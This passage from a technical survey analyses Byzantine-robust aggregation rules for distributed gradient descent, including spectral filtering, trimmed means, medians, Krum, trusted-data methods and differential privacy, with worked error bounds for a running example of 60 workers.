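2. Compute the weighted average and the weighted covariance. If the top eigenvalue is below a threshold, return the average.
3. Otherwise take the top eigenvector v, and score each vector by its squared distance from the average along v.
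4. Multiply each weight by 1 − score/(largest score), rescale the weights to sum to 1, drop the vectors whose weight is now zero, and go back to step 2.

Suppose the five bad vectors are 12 units from the truth along v. The overall average moves by 1, so each bad vector scores 11² = 121, while an honest one scores 2 on average. If no honest vector scores above 121, one pass removes all five bad vectors, and a typical honest vector loses under 2% of its weight. Honest vectors may well lose weight in other cases too. The argument only requires that the bad vectors account for most of the total score whenever the top eigenvalue is too large, so that each pass removes at least as much bad weight as honest weight.

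The attacker does better by staying just under the threshold. With very many workers, Zhu and colleagues set the threshold at 2(1 − δ)s²/(1 − 2δ)², which is 2.64s² for δ = 1/12. If the honest variance along v is 1, the bad vectors can sit about 4.75 units away without triggering a pass. They then shift the average by about 0.40, compared with the lower bound of 0.316 for bounded variance.

Zhu and colleagues estimate that filtering takes about δn²d³ operations, compared with nd for a coordinate-wise median. A covariance matrix for a million parameters would have 10¹² entries. With only 60 workers, the server can avoid building it by using the 60 × 60 matrix of inner products between the centred vectors, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues. Computing those products takes about 3.6 billion multiplications, and later passes can reuse them. Each pass removes at least one vector. Diakonikolas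 and Kane note that the reweighting version may need about as many passes as there are bad vectors, while versions that remove vectors at random usually finish in a few. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) proves that a randomised variant achieves the same order of error as the original filter for corrupted fractions up to 1/12.

SMEA, which *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) lists as optimal, also obtains a small top eigenvalue, but by brute force. It examines every set of n − f vectors and averages the set whose covariance has the smallest top eigenvalue. With 60 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, there are 5,461,512 such sets. SMEA is optimal with respect to a robustness coefficient κ that measures spread by the largest eigenvalue. According to *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026), switching to this measure can improve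 error bounds by up to √d.

### Upper and lower bounds for training

Zhu and colleagues carry these rates over from one average to a full training run with a strongly convex loss. Each honest worker holds m samples, and s² is now the variance of a single sample's gradient in the worst direction. They prove that for any protocol, with unlimited computing power, there is a problem on which the distance to the best parameters is at least of order

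s·√(δ/m + d/(nm)).

The proof uses the loss ‖w − z‖², where w is the parameter vector and z a data point. The gradient of a worker's loss is then 2(w − z̄), where z̄ is the average of that worker's data. Gradients from any number of rounds therefore give the server no more information than z̄, and training reduces to estimating one mean. For the corruption term, the proof reuses the two-case argument from one dimension, with a rare large value that each sample takes with probability about δ/m. A worker's average of m samples then differs from 0 with probability about δ, which is the most the attacker can imitate.

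The introduction to their paper gives the target rate with δ/√m, the Gaussian form, instead of √(δ/m). The theorem rules out δ/√m for noise with bounded covariance.

Their upper bounds, written as squared errors without the factor s², are as follows. D is the diameter of the set of allowed parameters, and "log" means ln(1 + nmDL).

| Method | Squared error, up to constants | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|
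| Coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean | δd/m + d²/(nm), up to logarithms | 1/2 |
| Filtering, first threshold | δ/m + d²/(nm), up to logarithms | 1/2 |
| Filtering, second threshold | δ/m + d(ln d + log)/(nm) | not determined |
| Bucketing, then filtering | δ/m + d·log/(nm) | not determined |
| Lower bound | δ/m + d/(nm) | 1/2 |

The extra d in the second row comes from reusing the data. The parameters at round 50 depend on the same samples that produce the gradient at round 50, so the proof has to cover every parameter vector that training might visit. It uses a grid of points whose number grows exponentially in d, so the failure probability δ at each point must be exponentially small in d, and log(1/δ) is then of order d. In the basic analysis of filtering, log(1/δ) multiplies d, which gives d². With the second threshold, it is added to d instead, and the total stays of order d.

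Bucketing removes the remaining ln d. The server randomly divides the workers into groups, averages the gradients within each group, and then filters the group averages. For 60 workers, 5 of them bad, and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives 12 groups of five workers. At most five of these groups contain a bad worker.

The last two rows therefore match the lower bound in δ, m, n and d up to logarithmic factors, one of which remains even after bucketing. Nobody has shown that the near-optimal versions tolerate corrupted fractions up to 1/2, and Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a simple method can combine the optimal rate, linear running time and a high breakdown point. The upper bound on the distance also carries a factor of 1/μ from the curvature of the loss. The lower bound uses a single loss with a fixed curvature, so it does not show whether that factor is necessary.

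### A million parameters and 60 workers

Suppose the noise is isotropic with d = 1,000,000, n = 60 and a total variance of 1, so that s² = 10⁻⁶. The bottom row of the first table applies, with a sampling floor of 0.018 and a corruption floor of at most 10⁻⁷, so five Byzantine workers do not change the order of the optimal error. The corruption floor would match the sampling floor only with d/δ = 12 million workers under bounded covariance, or d/δ² = 144 million under Gaussian noise.

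The √d penalty of the simple rules also mostly disappears, because their corruption error now adds to a sampling error that also grows with d. With Gaussian noise, the coordinate-wise median has a squared error of about 0.013 from corruption and 0.029 from sampling, for a total of 0.042, a little over twice the floor. If the server knows only that the covariance is bounded, a trimmed mean has a squared error of order σ²(δ + 1/n) against a floor of order σ²/n, so it exceeds the floor by a factor of about 1 + f = 6. In distance the factor is 2.4, compared with 1,000 in the many-worker theory.

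The standard guarantee for filtering becomes vacuous in this regime. With a 10% failure probability, the first threshold of Zhu and colleagues is about 8.5 million times s², while the total variance is only a million times s². The filter would therefore never act on vectors of ordinary length, and the server would return the plain average. Sixty honest vectors in a million dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so each non-zero eigenvalue of their covariance is close to d/n = 16,700 times s². Five identical bad vectors of the same length as the honest ones produce an eigenvalue of about 76,000 times s². A threshold set from the data, between these two values, would however catch them.

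The inner products between the received vectors vary far more when typical noise fills about 100 directions than when it fills a million, so the server can use them to tell these cases apart. But it can still miss a direction in which honest gradients deviate rarely but by a lot. If one honest gradient in a thousand deviates by 3.2σ along some line, this adds only 1% to the total variance but reduces the stable rank from a million to about 100. In about 95% of rounds, none of the 55 honest workers would show this deviation. To use the bottom row of the table rather than a higher one, the server has to assume that no such direction exists or look for one over many rounds.

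One workaround for large d is to split the parameters into blocks and filter each block separately, as Zhu and colleagues do in their experiments with blocks of 1,000. The attacker can do maximum damage in every block, so with K blocks the corruption error grows by up to √K. For a million parameters that factor is about 32, far below √d = 1,000, but 60 workers are still too few for a block of 1,000.

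The other workaround assumes that only k coordinates of the true gradient are non-zero. *Outlier-Robust Sparse Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2022) describes efficient methods that need roughly k² ln d vectors. If we ignore constants and the dependence on δ, 60 workers would be enough for k = 2.

### What fast algorithms do not reach

For noise with bounded covariance, a fast algorithm can achieve the optimal order of error. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that bucketing followed by filtering attains σ/√n + √δ·s. A version of filtering works even when the server does not know s. Before 2016, every known polynomial-time estimator had an error of order √(δd)·s, even with unlimited data.

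Gaussian noise is harder to handle efficiently. Tukey's median reaches an error of order δ·s, but computing it is NP-hard in general. Filtering reaches δ√(ln(1/δ))·s, which is larger by a factor of 1.6 at δ = 1/12 and 2.6 at δ = 1/1,000. Whether a fast algorithm can close this gap depends on what the attacker can do. If the attacker can delete honest vectors as well as add bad ones, any improvement takes more than polynomial time for statistical query algorithms, which access the data only through approximate averages of functions they choose. If the attacker can only add vectors, as with a fixed set of Byzantine workers, a more elaborate filter cited by Diakonikolas and Kane reaches order δ·s in polynomial time.

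The gap is wider for noise with more than two bounded moments. In one dimension, the error was of order δ^(1 − 1/k) for noise with k bounded moments, and fast algorithms reach that order in d dimensions if they know the covariance. Diakonikolas and colleagues point to hardness results suggesting that no efficient method beats √δ without this knowledge. With four bounded moments and one bad worker in 1,000, the two errors are 0.0056 and 0.032, ignoring constants. Gradient noise changes throughout training, so a server rarely knows its covariance.

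The k² in the sparse case may also come from requiring the algorithm to be fast. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (2016) examines whether robustness alone makes fast algorithms need more data than the problem itself requires, with sparse mean estimation as one of two test cases.

### A trusted dataset at the server

When at least half the workers are Byzantine, the server can at best produce a list of candidate gradients, but a few trusted examples allow it to choose among them. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) named learning with such examples the semi-verified model and showed that it and list-decodable learning can be reduced to each other. A server that ignores the workers and uses only its N₀ trusted examples has an error of order s·√(d/N₀). Earlier methods that compare each worker's gradient with the one computed from the trusted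 examples have errors of the same order.

*High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (Liu, Huang et al., 2026) removes the d. If a fraction α = 1 − δ of the workers is honest, the attacker can build about 1/α clusters of vectors, each as plausible as the honest one, but the centres of so few clusters differ along fewer than 1/α directions. The method filters the workers' vectors until fewer than p directions have a suspiciously large variance, where p is a multiple of 1/α. It then takes the p noisiest directions from the trusted gradient and the rest from the average of the remaining workers, so the trusted data contribute noise in p directions instead of d.

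With at least about d/α workers, the error is of order

(s/√α)·(1/√N₀ + 1/√m).

If the attacker can choose which workers to corrupt after seeing their gradients, 1/√m becomes 1/√(αm). Liu and colleagues prove lower bounds of the same form, up to constants, that hold with probability of about one half. In an earlier version under the same title, Zhao and Wan (2023) point out that even one trusted example can be enough. With d = 1,000,000, m = N₀ = 1 and 80% of the workers Byzantine, the trusted example alone has an error of about 1,000·s. With five million workers, the theorem, including its constants, guarantees an error of about 61·s.

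The lower bound in that earlier version rests on d candidate problems. In candidate i, every honest vector has a large value in coordinate i, and each other coordinate takes that value with probability α/2, its negative with the same probability, and 0 otherwise. The attacker chooses the remaining vectors so that the workers' vectors look the same whichever candidate is true, and only the trusted examples can be used to tell the candidates apart. When d is a million and α = 0.2, this construction supports the bound for only about five trusted examples, although Zhao and Wan state it for up to nine. Each trusted example is consistent with about a tenth of the remaining false candidates, so about 10,000 are left after two examples, ten after five, and almost certainly none after nine. The number of trusted examples for which the argument is sound grows with ln d.

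The need for d/α workers is a severe restriction. With 60 workers, 40 of them bad, and a million parameters, the theorem guarantees a squared error of at least 72σ² when m = 1, while a single trusted example gives an error of σ². Zhao and Wan acknowledge that they have no good bound when d is far larger than n.

The method performs better in experiments than its theory guarantees. Liu and colleagues tested it with 500 workers, 400 of them Byzantine, and 50 trusted examples. On linear regression, it performed about as well as the older methods with 20 parameters and outperformed them with 50 and 100. It also generally did better on a digit-recognition network with about 25,000 parameters, for which the theorem gives no guarantee. The regression experiments used p = 5, though the proof requires p > 40.

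The attacker must not see the trusted data. If it does, it can reflect half of the honest vectors through the trusted average, creating two mirror-image clusters equally far from that average. The server then cannot choose between them and does no better than with the trusted data alone.

A trusted dataset of this kind helps less when most workers are honest. As δ goes to 0, the guarantee above does not improve beyond s·(1/√N₀ + 1/√m), while the corruption term for ordinary filtering, √(δ/m)·s, goes to zero. With 5 bad workers out of 60, that term is 0.29s/√m, so filtering alone would do better if there are enough workers for its guarantee to apply.

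## Accounting for the samples each worker holds

A worker that averages the gradients of m examples before sending cuts the variance of its vector from σ² to σ²/m. The corruption floors so far scale with the spread of one honest vector, so each falls by a factor of √m, but averaging does not always turn a floor that scales with √δ into one that scales with δ. In the running example with m = 100, the 60 workers hold 6,000 examples, 500 of them on Byzantine machines, and σ² = 1 is now the variance of a single example's gradient. The calculations below concern one coordinate unless d appears.

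### The floor for Gaussian data

For Gaussian examples, as noted earlier, Yin and colleagues prove a floor of order

δσ/√m + σ/√(nm).

For the corruption term, δσ/√m, they apply the two-case argument to everything a worker holds instead of to one number.

1. Stack a worker's m examples into one long vector. It is Gaussian, with mean (μ, …, μ) and standard deviation σ in every direction.
2. If the two cases have means μ₁ and μ₂, the means of the long vectors lie √m·|μ₁ − μ₂| apart.
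3. The attacker can hide the difference as long as the long vectors' distributions have total variation distance at most δ/(1 − δ). Gaussians whose means lie 2σδ/(1 − δ) apart satisfy this.
4. Dividing by √m gives two indistinguishable means with a gap of 2σδ/((1 − δ)√m).

The exact Gaussian formula gives a floor of 0.0114σ in the running example, a tenth of its value when each worker holds a single example. The proof covers a worker's whole dataset, so the floor would stay the same even if workers sent all their raw data.

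The floor falls as m grows only because the corrupted examples are grouped by worker. If an attacker could corrupt one example in twelve at random across all 60 workers, the floor would stay at 0.114σ however many examples each worker held. Here, a Byzantine worker has to send a value that could pass for the average gradient of 100 honest examples, which rarely lies more than 0.3σ from the true gradient.

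More data per worker shrinks both terms at the same rate, so it does not change which of them is larger.

### The median and the trimmed mean

Yin and colleagues analyse two versions of gradient descent in which the server combines the gradients coordinate by coordinate. One uses the median and the other uses the trimmed mean, which drops a fraction β of the values at each end, with β at least δ.

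For a strongly convex loss, the distance from the median version's final parameters to the best ones is at most of order

(σ/μ)·(δ/√m + √(d·log/(nm)) + S/m),

where μ is again the strong-convexity constant and "log" is a logarithm that grows with n, m and the size of the parameter set. S is a cap on each coordinate's absolute skewness, E|z|³/(E z²)^(3/2), which is 1.6 for a Gaussian and never less than 1. Besides smoothness, the proof assumes only bounded variance and a finite S.

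The extra term S/m appears because the median of a skewed distribution is generally not its mean. Suppose single examples follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. The median of one example is 0.693, so with m = 1 the server would be off by 0.307 even with infinitely many honest workers. The average of 100 examples has a nearly symmetric distribution with median 0.9967, which reduces the error to 0.0033. The Berry–Esseen theorem bounds how far the distribution of an average of m examples can be from normal, and this bound shrinks as S/√m. Multiplying it by the standard deviation of one worker's average, σ/√m, gives σS/m.

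When S is near 1, this term is no larger than the sampling term if m ≥ n, which is the condition Yin and colleagues give for the median to be order-optimal. The term also does not change the order of the error when δ ≥ 1/√m, because the corruption term then exceeds it. Earlier proofs for medians of averages showed only that the server does as well as one honest worker, so their error bound was of order σ/√m even with no attack.

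The theorem for the median also has a condition on size:

δ + √(d·ln(1 + nmL̂D)/(n(1 − δ))) + 0.4748·S/√m < 1/2,

where D is the diameter of the parameter set and L̂ is a smoothness constant. For the running example with one parameter, S = 1 and L̂D = 1, the left side is 0.083 + 0.398 + 0.047 = 0.53, so the theorem just fails to apply. The skewness constants can be a problem too. For a linear regression with features of ±1, Yin and colleagues prove S ≤ 480, and at that value the last term alone would call for more than 200,000 examples per worker. This is an artefact of a loose estimate. The deviation in that regression has a fourth moment of at most three times its squared variance, which implies S ≤ 3^(3/4), or about 2.3.

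The trimmed mean provably achieves an error of order δ/√m + 1/√(nm) in n, m and δ, up to logarithms, with no skewness term. The proof assumes that every coordinate of each example's gradient is sub-exponential, which is a stronger condition than bounded skewness. Unlike the median, the trimmed mean also requires the server to know an upper bound β on δ, and the error grows with β if this bound is loose.

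The proof for the trimmed mean uses the fact that a bad value that survives trimming lies between honest values, so it misses the truth by no more than the worst honest worker does. If s is that worst honest error and t is the error of the honest average, the trimmed mean is off by at most (t + 3βs)/(1 − 2β). In the running example with β = 1/12 and Gaussian data, t is typically 0.0135 and s about 0.25, so the bound is about 0.09, hardly better than one honest worker's typical error of 0.1. The trimmed mean performs much better than this bound guarantees. In the worst attack, the bad workers send five enormous values, and the server discards these along with the five lowest honest ones. With many workers in these proportions, the resulting shift is 0.018, compared with 0.0114 for both the median and the floor.

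Yin and colleagues also study a version with one round of communication. Each worker finds the parameters that minimise its own loss, and the server takes the coordinate-wise median of the results. They prove the median's rate for this method only for quadratic losses.

### The 2018 experiments

Yin and colleagues tested the rules on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and split its 60,000 training images at random among the workers. With gradient descent, the Byzantine workers replaced each label y with 9 − y and then computed gradients as usual. In the one-round test, they trained on random labels. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

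| Model | Workers | Average, no attack | Average | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40, 2 bad | 88.0 | 76.8 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Convolutional network | 10, 1 bad | 94.3 | 77.3 | 87.4 | 90.7 |
| Logistic regression, one round | 10, 1 bad | 91.8 | 83.7 | 89.0 | not tested |

The plain average lost between 8 and 17 points to a small minority of bad workers whose gradients had ordinary sizes, and both robust rules recovered much of the loss. But the experiments are weak evidence about the floor. The bad workers did not look at the honest gradients or coordinate, so a deliberate attacker could do more damage. Each experiment used one value of m, so none tests the 1/√m scaling. The logistic regression has 7,850 parameters, far too many for the median theorem to apply. With 40 workers, the square-root term in the theorem's size condition is about 48, while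 the whole sum has to stay below 0.5. The gradient-descent runs had probably not finished training, since without an attack the same model reached only 88.0% here, compared with 91.8% in the one-round test.

### An earlier rate with √δ

A year earlier, Chen and colleagues had proved that a different rule achieves an error of order √(dδ/m). The server averages the gradients within k fixed groups of workers, much as in bucketing, and takes the geometric median of the k averages. A single bad worker can corrupt its group's average, so k must be greater than 2f. For five bad workers, k = 12 is enough.

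Grouping makes each average more accurate but raises the corrupted fraction from 1/12 to as much as 5/12. When almost half the points are bad, a median can be about as far from the truth as a typical clean point, so its error is of the order of one group's error, √(k/(nm)) = √(12/6,000) = 0.045. Since k is proportional to f, this scales as √(δ/m). The guarantee is looser, because the lemma places the geometric median within seven times the distance of the farthest clean group from the truth. That bound is at least about 0.31 here, compared with a typical error of 0.1 for one honest worker's own average.

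Chen and colleagues assumed sub-exponential gradients, and under that assumption the √δ was avoidable. They suspected this, writing that the factor of √f between their rate and the fault-free rate "may not be fundamental". The trimmed mean removed it, at least in the dependence on δ, n and m. Su and Xu (2018), in *Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning*, used spectral filtering to remove the dimension from the corruption term. Their error is of order √(δ/m) + √(d/(nm)), which matches the fault-free order when f is at most of order d.

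### Why bounded variance keeps the √δ

Suppose we assume only that a single example has variance at most σ², and each worker averages m examples. For a fixed distribution, the central limit theorem makes this average roughly normal once m is large enough. That does not guarantee that the Gaussian floor applies, because a minimax bound allows the distribution to depend on m, and the distribution can include an event so rare that most workers have no example of it.

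1. In case 1, each example equals +32.4σ with probability 1/1,050, and 0 otherwise. In case 2, the large value is −32.4σ. Both distributions have variance σ².
2. A worker's 100 examples are all zero with probability (1 − 1/1,050)¹⁰⁰ = 10/11. So one honest worker in eleven, or five of the 55, holds a large value, and its average is ±0.324σ.
3. The five Byzantine workers send datasets with a large value of the opposite sign.
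4. The server receives, on average, 50 zeros, five copies of +0.324σ and five of −0.324σ, in both cases.

The true mean is +0.031σ or −0.031σ, and the best estimate is 0. Sending raw examples would not help, because the two kinds of non-zero dataset are equally common. This construction is nearly the worst possible. With very many workers, the smallest achievable error for a vector of variance σ² was 0.316σ, so for an average of 100 examples it is at most 0.0316σ. The smallest achievable error at these proportions is therefore between 0.0309σ and 0.0316σ.

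In general, the rare value has probability about δ/m and can be as large as σ√(m/δ), so it can move the mean by σ√(δ/m). Zhu and colleagues use a one-sided version of this argument to derive the corruption term in their lower bound. In their version, the honest data either contain the rare value or are all zero. Their printed proof gives the distance between the two cases as (1 − p)^m, where p is the probability of the rare value. The correct distance is 1 − (1 − p)^m, and the argument is sound with that correction.

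Ignoring constants, the Gaussian lower bound in the running example is 0.021, the sum of a corruption term of 0.0083 and a sampling term of 0.0129. Under bounded variance, the corruption term rises to 0.029 and the total to 0.042. Reducing that corruption term to 0.0083 would require 1/δ = 12 times as much data per worker, or 1,200 examples each.

This construction lies outside the class that Yin and colleagues consider for the median. Its absolute skewness is about 32, so the skewness part of their size condition is 1.5, three times the limit for the whole sum. A cap on higher moments limits the rare value directly. If the k-th moment of one example is at most of order σᵏ, the value can be no larger than about σ(m/δ)^(1/k), and it moves the mean by about σ(δ/m)^(1 − 1/k). That is less than the Gaussian term δσ/√m once m exceeds

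δ^(−2/(k − 2)).

With δ = 1/12, this is 144 examples per worker for k = 3 and 12 for k = 4. For k = 2, no number of examples is enough. The calculation covers only this attack, but for k = 3 its threshold, m = 1/δ², is also where the median's skewness term drops below its corruption term.

Both the total amount of data and how it is divided among workers therefore matter. The table compares ways of splitting 6,000 examples among different numbers of workers, where one worker in twelve is Byzantine and σ = 1. Constants are omitted.

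| Workers | Examples each | Sampling | Corruption, Gaussian | Corruption, bounded variance | Median's skewness term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 1 bad | 500 | 0.013 | 0.0037 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| 60, 5 bad | 100 | 0.013 | 0.0083 | 0.029 | 0.010 |
| 600, 50 bad | 10 | 0.013 | 0.026 | 0.091 | 0.10 |
| 6,000, 500 bad | 1 | 0.013 | 0.083 | 0.29 | 1.0 |

The same data on fewer workers give a lower floor, provided that the corrupted fraction stays the same.

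### Workers that add noise for privacy

Gradients can reveal the data used to compute them, so workers may add noise to what they send. The standard guarantee is differential privacy. A procedure is (ε, ω)-differentially private if replacing one example can raise the probability of any set of outputs from p to at most e^ε p + ω. The usual symbol for ω is δ.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, consider a server that follows the protocol but may try to learn about the data. Each worker must then protect its own messages. For any such method that also tolerates f Byzantine workers, they prove that the gap between the final training loss and the best possible one is at least of order

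d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n)·1/(ε²m²) + (f/n)·G²,

ignoring logarithms. The loss in the proof is a squared distance, so these are squared errors, for examples whose length is about 1. The terms are the cost of privacy alone, the cost of combining privacy with robustness, and the cost of robustness when workers hold different data.

The error terms due to privacy fall as 1/m², faster than the 1/m of sampling noise. One example can change an average of m clipped gradients by at most order 1/m, so the standard deviation of the noise needed to hide it can shrink at that rate. The formula has the same form as the lower bound for bounded covariance. If each worker adds noise of variance s² = 1/(εm)² in every direction, the first two terms are the sampling error, ds²/n, and the corruption error, of order δs². With Gaussian noise alone, the corruption error could be as small as order δ²s², but the proof of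 the lower bound uses workers whose data differ.

That proof starts from one worker's private dataset, adds f datasets filled with −1 and n − f − 1 filled with +1, and runs the robust method on all of them. The method must be accurate whichever n − f workers are honest, so its output estimates the private dataset's average with an error at most of order (n − f)/(f + 1) times the guaranteed error. Known limits on private estimation from m examples then give a lower bound on the guaranteed error.

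The combined term exceeds the privacy term only when d is smaller than f. With 60 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, m = 100 and ε = 1, the combined term is about 8 × 10⁻⁶. The privacy term is d/600,000, or about 1.7 for a million parameters. That is worse than always answering zero, which has a squared error of at most 1 for examples of length 1. Reducing the privacy term to 0.01 would take about 1,300 examples per worker. The theorem as stated does not cover these figures, because for n = 60 and m = 100 it requires ε to be at most about 0.011. Allouah and colleagues note that another known technique removes this restriction but gives a slightly weaker bound.

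Their own method matches the bound for smooth, strongly convex losses, up to a factor of log(1/ω) in the privacy term. Workers clip each example's gradient, add Gaussian noise and send a running average, and the server combines these with SMEA, the brute-force rule described earlier. With a coordinate-wise or geometric median instead, the upper bound on the error from combining privacy and robustness is d times larger, which makes it f times the privacy term. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, describe a newer filter, CAF, as an efficient variant of SMEA.

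The bound concerns the loss on the training data, so it leaves out the generalisation error, which is the gap between that loss and the loss on new data. Boudou and colleagues study this gap too. When privacy is weak, extra noise widens the gap because it gives Byzantine workers more room to influence the aggregate, but when privacy is strong, extra noise narrows it. The change comes roughly where Byzantine workers can no longer tell whether a particular example is in the honest data. Stronger privacy can therefore narrow the gap while the training loss gets worse.

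If workers trust the server, it can add the noise itself, once per round, after combining the gradients. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, study this case with a stricter guarantee that hides a worker's entire dataset. They prove that the squared distance to the best parameters is at least of order

(f/n)·G²/μ² + (1 + f/n)·d·G²·log(1/ω)/(μ²ε²(n − f)²),

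and give a method that matches it for strongly convex losses. Adding noise after a robust rule is not enough by itself, because one worker can change the output of such a rule a great deal. In their method, the server first mixes each worker's message with the previous round's noisy aggregate, which limits how much any one worker can change the result.

Since f/n is below 1/2, the factor 1 + f/n is below 1.5, so combining privacy with robustness adds nothing to the bound's order of magnitude beyond what each contributes separately. The privacy term falls with the square of the number of honest workers, but with a million parameters and ε = 1, it takes about 3,500 honest workers, ignoring the logarithm, to bring it down to the corruption term at δ = 1/12.

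The number of examples per worker, m, does not appear in this bound because, in the worst case, a worker holds m copies of the same example, and the extra copies add no information. If the workers instead draw their examples from one distribution, their average gradients differ only by sampling noise, so G² is about σ²/m and the bound decreases as m grows.

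## Choosing an aggregation rule and comparing it with the lower bound

A server that knows its floor still has to choose a rule, and the usual yardstick for comparing rules is the robustness coefficient κ. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, define it without any reference to probability. A rule F has coefficient κ if, for any n vectors x₁, …, xₙ and any set S containing n − f of them,

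‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²,

where x̄_S is the average of the vectors in S. The right-hand side is κ times the mean squared spread of S.

The inequality must hold for every S because the server does not know which workers are honest. The definition does not restrict how the honest vectors arise, so a coefficient holds for any noise and any differences between workers' data. Published coefficients are upper bounds on the smallest κ that works, which Bareilles and colleagues write as κ*, and they can be much larger than κ*.

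A rule's expected squared distance from the honest average is at most κ times the expected spread of the honest gradients, which is 54/55 · σ² for 55 independent gradients of variance σ². For κ = 0.1, this bound is 0.098σ². A rule with κ = 1 may be as far from the average as a typical honest gradient, and the server then gains little from having 60 workers.

### The floor for every rule

Suppose 55 workers send 0 and five send 1.

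1. The 55 zeros might be the honest set. Their spread is zero, so a rule with any finite κ must return exactly 0.
2. The honest set might instead be the five ones and 50 of the zeros. Its average is 1/11 and its spread is 10/121.
3. The rule has returned 0, so its squared error is 1/121, which is a tenth of the spread.

Hence κ ≥ 0.1. The same steps with f ones and n − f zeros give κ ≥ f/(n − 2f) for every rule. The earlier example with 50 zeros, five values at +a and five at −a also gave 0.1, so the bound does not depend on using a set with no spread. At the breakdown point, with 30 bad workers out of 60, no finite κ exists.

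### Five rules and their published coefficients

- Krum scores each vector by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f nearest neighbours, counting itself, and returns the vector with the lowest score. (The 2017 version used slightly fewer neighbours.) The cost is of order dn².
- The coordinate-wise median costs order dn. When n is even, it averages the two middle values of each coordinate.
- The geometric median has no closed formula. Servers approximate it by averaging the vectors repeatedly, each time giving less weight to those far from the current estimate. Each pass costs order dn.
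- The trimmed mean, with f values dropped at each end of every coordinate, costs order dn·log n because of the sorting.
- Centred clipping applies the clipping step described earlier to whole vectors. It clips them to within τ of a guess v, usually the previous round's output, and moves v to the average of the results. The server can repeat this, and each pass costs order dn.

For a million parameters and 60 workers, Krum computes 1,770 pairwise distances, which requires about 1.8 billion squared differences. The coordinate-wise median processes only 60 million numbers.

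The table gives the coefficients that Allouah and colleagues prove for four of the rules and the one that Shi and colleagues derive for centred clipping.

| Rule | Published κ | 5 bad in 60 | 1 bad in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6 · f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 0.66 | 0.0060 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4 · (1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 4.84 | 4.0 |
| Geometric median | 4 · (1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 4.84 | 4.0 |
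| Krum | 6 · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Centred clipping | 18√2 · δ · √(n − f) | 15.7 | 0.80 |
| Floor for every rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.10 | 0.0010 |

The proof for the geometric median shows where such numbers come from. Let D be the distance from the rule's output to the honest average. Moving the estimate from the honest average to the output brings it closer to each Byzantine vector by at most D, and takes it farther from each honest vector by at least D minus twice that vector's distance from the honest average. The output minimizes the total distance to all the vectors, so the total decrease in distance must be at least as large as the total increase. This gives D ≤ 2(n − f)/(n − 2f) times the honest vectors' average distance from their mean. In the running example the factor is 2.2, and its square is 4.84.

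Krum's proof also uses overlap. The gradient Krum selects has a score no higher than the average honest score, which is at most 110 times the honest spread in the running example. At least 50 of its 55 neighbours are honest, so it cannot be far from those 50, and the triangle inequality then gives the bound of 6.6.

Centred clipping with a fixed radius does not meet the definition for any finite κ. In the example of 55 zeros and five ones, a server that starts at v = 0 with a radius of 1 returns 5/60 instead of 0, and any other fixed radius also gives a non-zero answer. The coefficient of 15.7 can hold only if the radius shrinks with the honest spread, which the server does not observe. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) leaves open how to design a version that sets its own radius.

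The original analysis of clipping, in Karimireddy and colleagues' 2021 paper, bounds the error in terms of ρ², the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. For corrupted fractions up to 0.1, it guarantees a squared error of at most 4,000δρ² plus a term for the starting guess, which each pass multiplies by 9.7δ. With δ = 1/12 and ρ² = 2σ², the first term alone is 667σ², too large to be useful. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants. The earlier estimate for clipping around a good centre, an error of 2√δ·σ, gives a squared error of 0.33σ² at the same δ.

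### The trimmed mean attains the floor

The published coefficient of the trimmed mean is 6.6 times the lower bound. The whole gap comes from the proof, and the following argument closes it for one coordinate of the running example.

1. The trimmed mean averages 50 of the 60 values. Suppose q of these 50 are Byzantine.
2. At most 5 − q Byzantine values are then among the five that the server dropped at the top. At least q of the dropped values are therefore honest, and each of them is at least as large as every value the server kept.
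3. Replace the q Byzantine values with q of those honest ones. The average can only rise, so the trimmed mean is no larger than the average of some 50 honest values. The same argument at the bottom shows that it is no smaller than the average of another 50 honest values.
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of any 50 out of 55 numbers lies within √(5/50) standard deviations of the average of all 55.

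The squared error is thus at most 0.1 times the honest spread. Allouah and colleagues prove that a rule that treats coordinates separately has the same coefficient in any dimension as in one dimension, so the trimmed mean also has κ = 0.1 with a million parameters. In general, the trimmed mean's coefficient is exactly f/(n − 2f). The difference from the published value is largest near the breakdown point. With 29 bad workers out of 60, the published formula gives 1,349, and the exact value is 14.5.

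No newer rule can therefore have a smaller κ than a trimmed mean, so a newer rule can improve on it only under a different measure of error. The coefficient κ compares a rule's error with the total spread of the honest vectors, so a coordinate-wise rule can be optimal by this measure. When error is compared with the variance in the worst direction instead, the trimmed mean loses a factor of up to √d in distance, and spectral filtering does better.

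### Why the medians and Krum fall short

The coordinate-wise median of 60 values is a trimmed mean that drops 29 values at each end. By the argument above, it lies between two averages of at least 26 honest values, so κ ≤ 29/26, or about 1.12. This bound is attained when 29 honest workers send 0 and the other 26 honest workers and all five Byzantine workers send 1. The median is then 1, because 31 of the 60 values are ones, while the honest average is about 0.47. The squared error is 29/26 times the honest spread.

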